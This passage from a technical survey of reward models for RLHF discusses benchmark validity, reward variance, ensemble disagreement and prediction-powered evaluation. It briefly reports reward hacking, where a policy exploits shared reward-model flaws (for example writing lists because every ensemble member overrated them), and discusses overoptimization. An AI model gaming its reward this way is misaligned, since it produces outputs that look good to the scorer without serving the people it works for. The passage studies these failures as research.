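The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different base from the policy's, were the best at choosing among finished answers but hardly improved the policy in training. Excluding the three bad reward models, benchmark score in this data correlates with results at 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. Among the nine reward models that shared the policy's base, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to training.

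Only three of the runs used a different base model, and it was the same one each time, so the effect may not be general. But a second setting of the KL penalty gave the same result, and other benchmarks also failed to predict the PPO results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, though nobody has shown that this caused the poor results.

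Other benchmarks measure something besides pairwise accuracy. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's internal vectors carry information about six aspects of preference, and reports that its scores correlate strongly with the performance of language models trained with those reward models. The *RewardBench 2* results suggest that this correlation needs checking with reward models and policies from different families.

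### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor guide for training. Policy gradient methods such as PPO change the policy in the direction

average of [r(x, y) − r̄] × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here r̄ is the average reward for the policy's answers to the prompt, and ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of answer y fastest. If all the answers get nearly the same reward, every term is close to 0 and the policy hardly changes.

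Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Suppose one reward model gives bad answers 0 and good ones 1, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.51. Both are perfectly accurate, but the second produces a gradient 100 times smaller. A less accurate model with more widely spread rewards could improve the policy faster.

Some algorithms divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in the training runs with MetricX. This corrects for scale but also magnifies small errors, and it can't create differences where there are none. If only 1% of the policy's answers are good and the rest all get the same low reward, then in 92% of groups of eight answers every reward is identical, and the policy can't learn anything from them.

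The variance also depends on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* stresses that the same reward model can give widely different scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. A benchmark that leaves out the policy can't measure this. Low variance might explain the weak PPO results with Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variances. A developer can check the variance without human ratings by scoring a few of the policy's answers to each of several hundred prompts.

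Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors even speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and this changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.10 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008, so the policy first shifts toward the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, that answer's logit falls slightly and the excellent answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01.

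They also prove that errors on answers the policy almost never writes do little harm. The proof requires these answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so it guarantees little for long runs. It also doesn't cover the collapse into the wrong language under MetricX, because 7.7% of the starting policy's translations were already in the wrong language.

Shang and colleagues used these results to weight each ranking mistake by the harm they expected it to do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

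### Disagreement within an ensemble

Reward models trained on the same pairs from different random starting points score the same answer differently. If their scores differ widely, some of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a warning sign that doesn't require human ratings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built the warning into the reward. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a gold reward model in place of people, and made a quarter of the training labels wrong. The policy then maximized either the lowest reward from any member of the ensemble or

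mean reward − λ × variance of the rewards

Suppose five members give one answer 2 points each and another answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The second has the higher mean, 2.8 against 2, but its variance is 2.16, so the first ranks higher if λ is above 0.37. Both methods almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

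Disagreement can reveal only the errors that members don't share. Let each member's error be the sum of a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance t². Averaging k members leaves an error variance of

s² + t²/k

while their disagreement reflects t² alone. If both variances are 0.5, five members reduce the total from 1 to 0.6, and no number of members gets it below 0.5. If t² is 0, the members agree perfectly and can all be wrong.

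*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind stopped all reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. For example, when every member overrated list-formatted answers, the policy learned to write lists.

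Averaging four quality estimation metrics brought no improvement, but an ensemble that included string-based metrics improved the choice of translations. Even models from different companies can share errors. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, the two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time when judging whether articles support their summaries, but no language model matched the human label more than 74% of the time. If their errors were independent, two such models would agree on only about 60% of summaries. Some of the extra agreement may come from cases where both models were right and the label was wrong, since human raters agreed only 73% of the time.

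Newer methods estimate uncertainty with a single model. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer, so that a policy can avoid answers whose range extends to low rewards. This takes less compute than running five models. But the range may be wide only because people's tastes differ, which more data won't change. It may also be narrow even when the training data contained nothing like the answer.

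URM-Llama-3.1 8B, whose accuracy varied widely between languages, also predicts a range. It would be useful to test whether its ranges widen in Hebrew, where it did worst. They may not, because LeVine and colleagues found that a reward model's confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy when the responses changed moderately. Calibration on a benchmark also predicted little in experiments by Wen and colleagues, where calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results.

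High disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect human ratings for those answers, but answers with low disagreement may need them too.

### A few human ratings and many metric scores

Human ratings are the only direct check on errors that all the models share, and they are expensive. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a metric to make a small number of them go further. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, compares two systems on many texts, of which people have rated a few. The estimated difference in quality between the systems is

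average human gap on rated texts + λ × (average metric gap on unrated texts − average metric gap on rated texts)

A gap is one system's score minus the other's on the same text. If the rated texts are a random sample, the two metric averages have the same expected value, so the term in brackets adds no bias, however biased the metric is. If the rated texts happen to favor one system, the metric's gap will tend to be larger on them than on the rest, and the term moves the estimate back. The best λ depends on how closely the human and metric gaps vary together, and can be 0.

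Suppose a reward model scores a trained policy 2.0 points above the starting policy on 5,000 unrated prompts. On 200 rated prompts, the gap is 2.1 points by the reward model's scores and 0.3 by human ratings. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.1) = 0.25, so the large gain in the reward model's scores has almost no influence on the result.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by drawing small samples from six fully rated WMT datasets. The 95% intervals that relied only on GEMBA's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

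The savings are modest. With many unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and metric gaps. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% of ratings, and saving half requires a correlation of 0.71. On WMT's 2022 data, the best metric for each language pair saved 16% for English–German, 14% for English–Russian and 9% for Chinese–English, while BLEU saved about 1%.

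The method suits unfamiliar data because a metric that works badly there saves fewer ratings but doesn't bias the answer. It needs ratings from a random sample of the same data. Ratings only for the texts that systems translated most differently, like those WMT collected in 2025, would need a further correction. With very few ratings, the standard significance test can report too many false differences, so Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer choice. All their experiments used translation, but the formula needs only scores for single outputs, so it should work equally well for comparing a policy before and after training.
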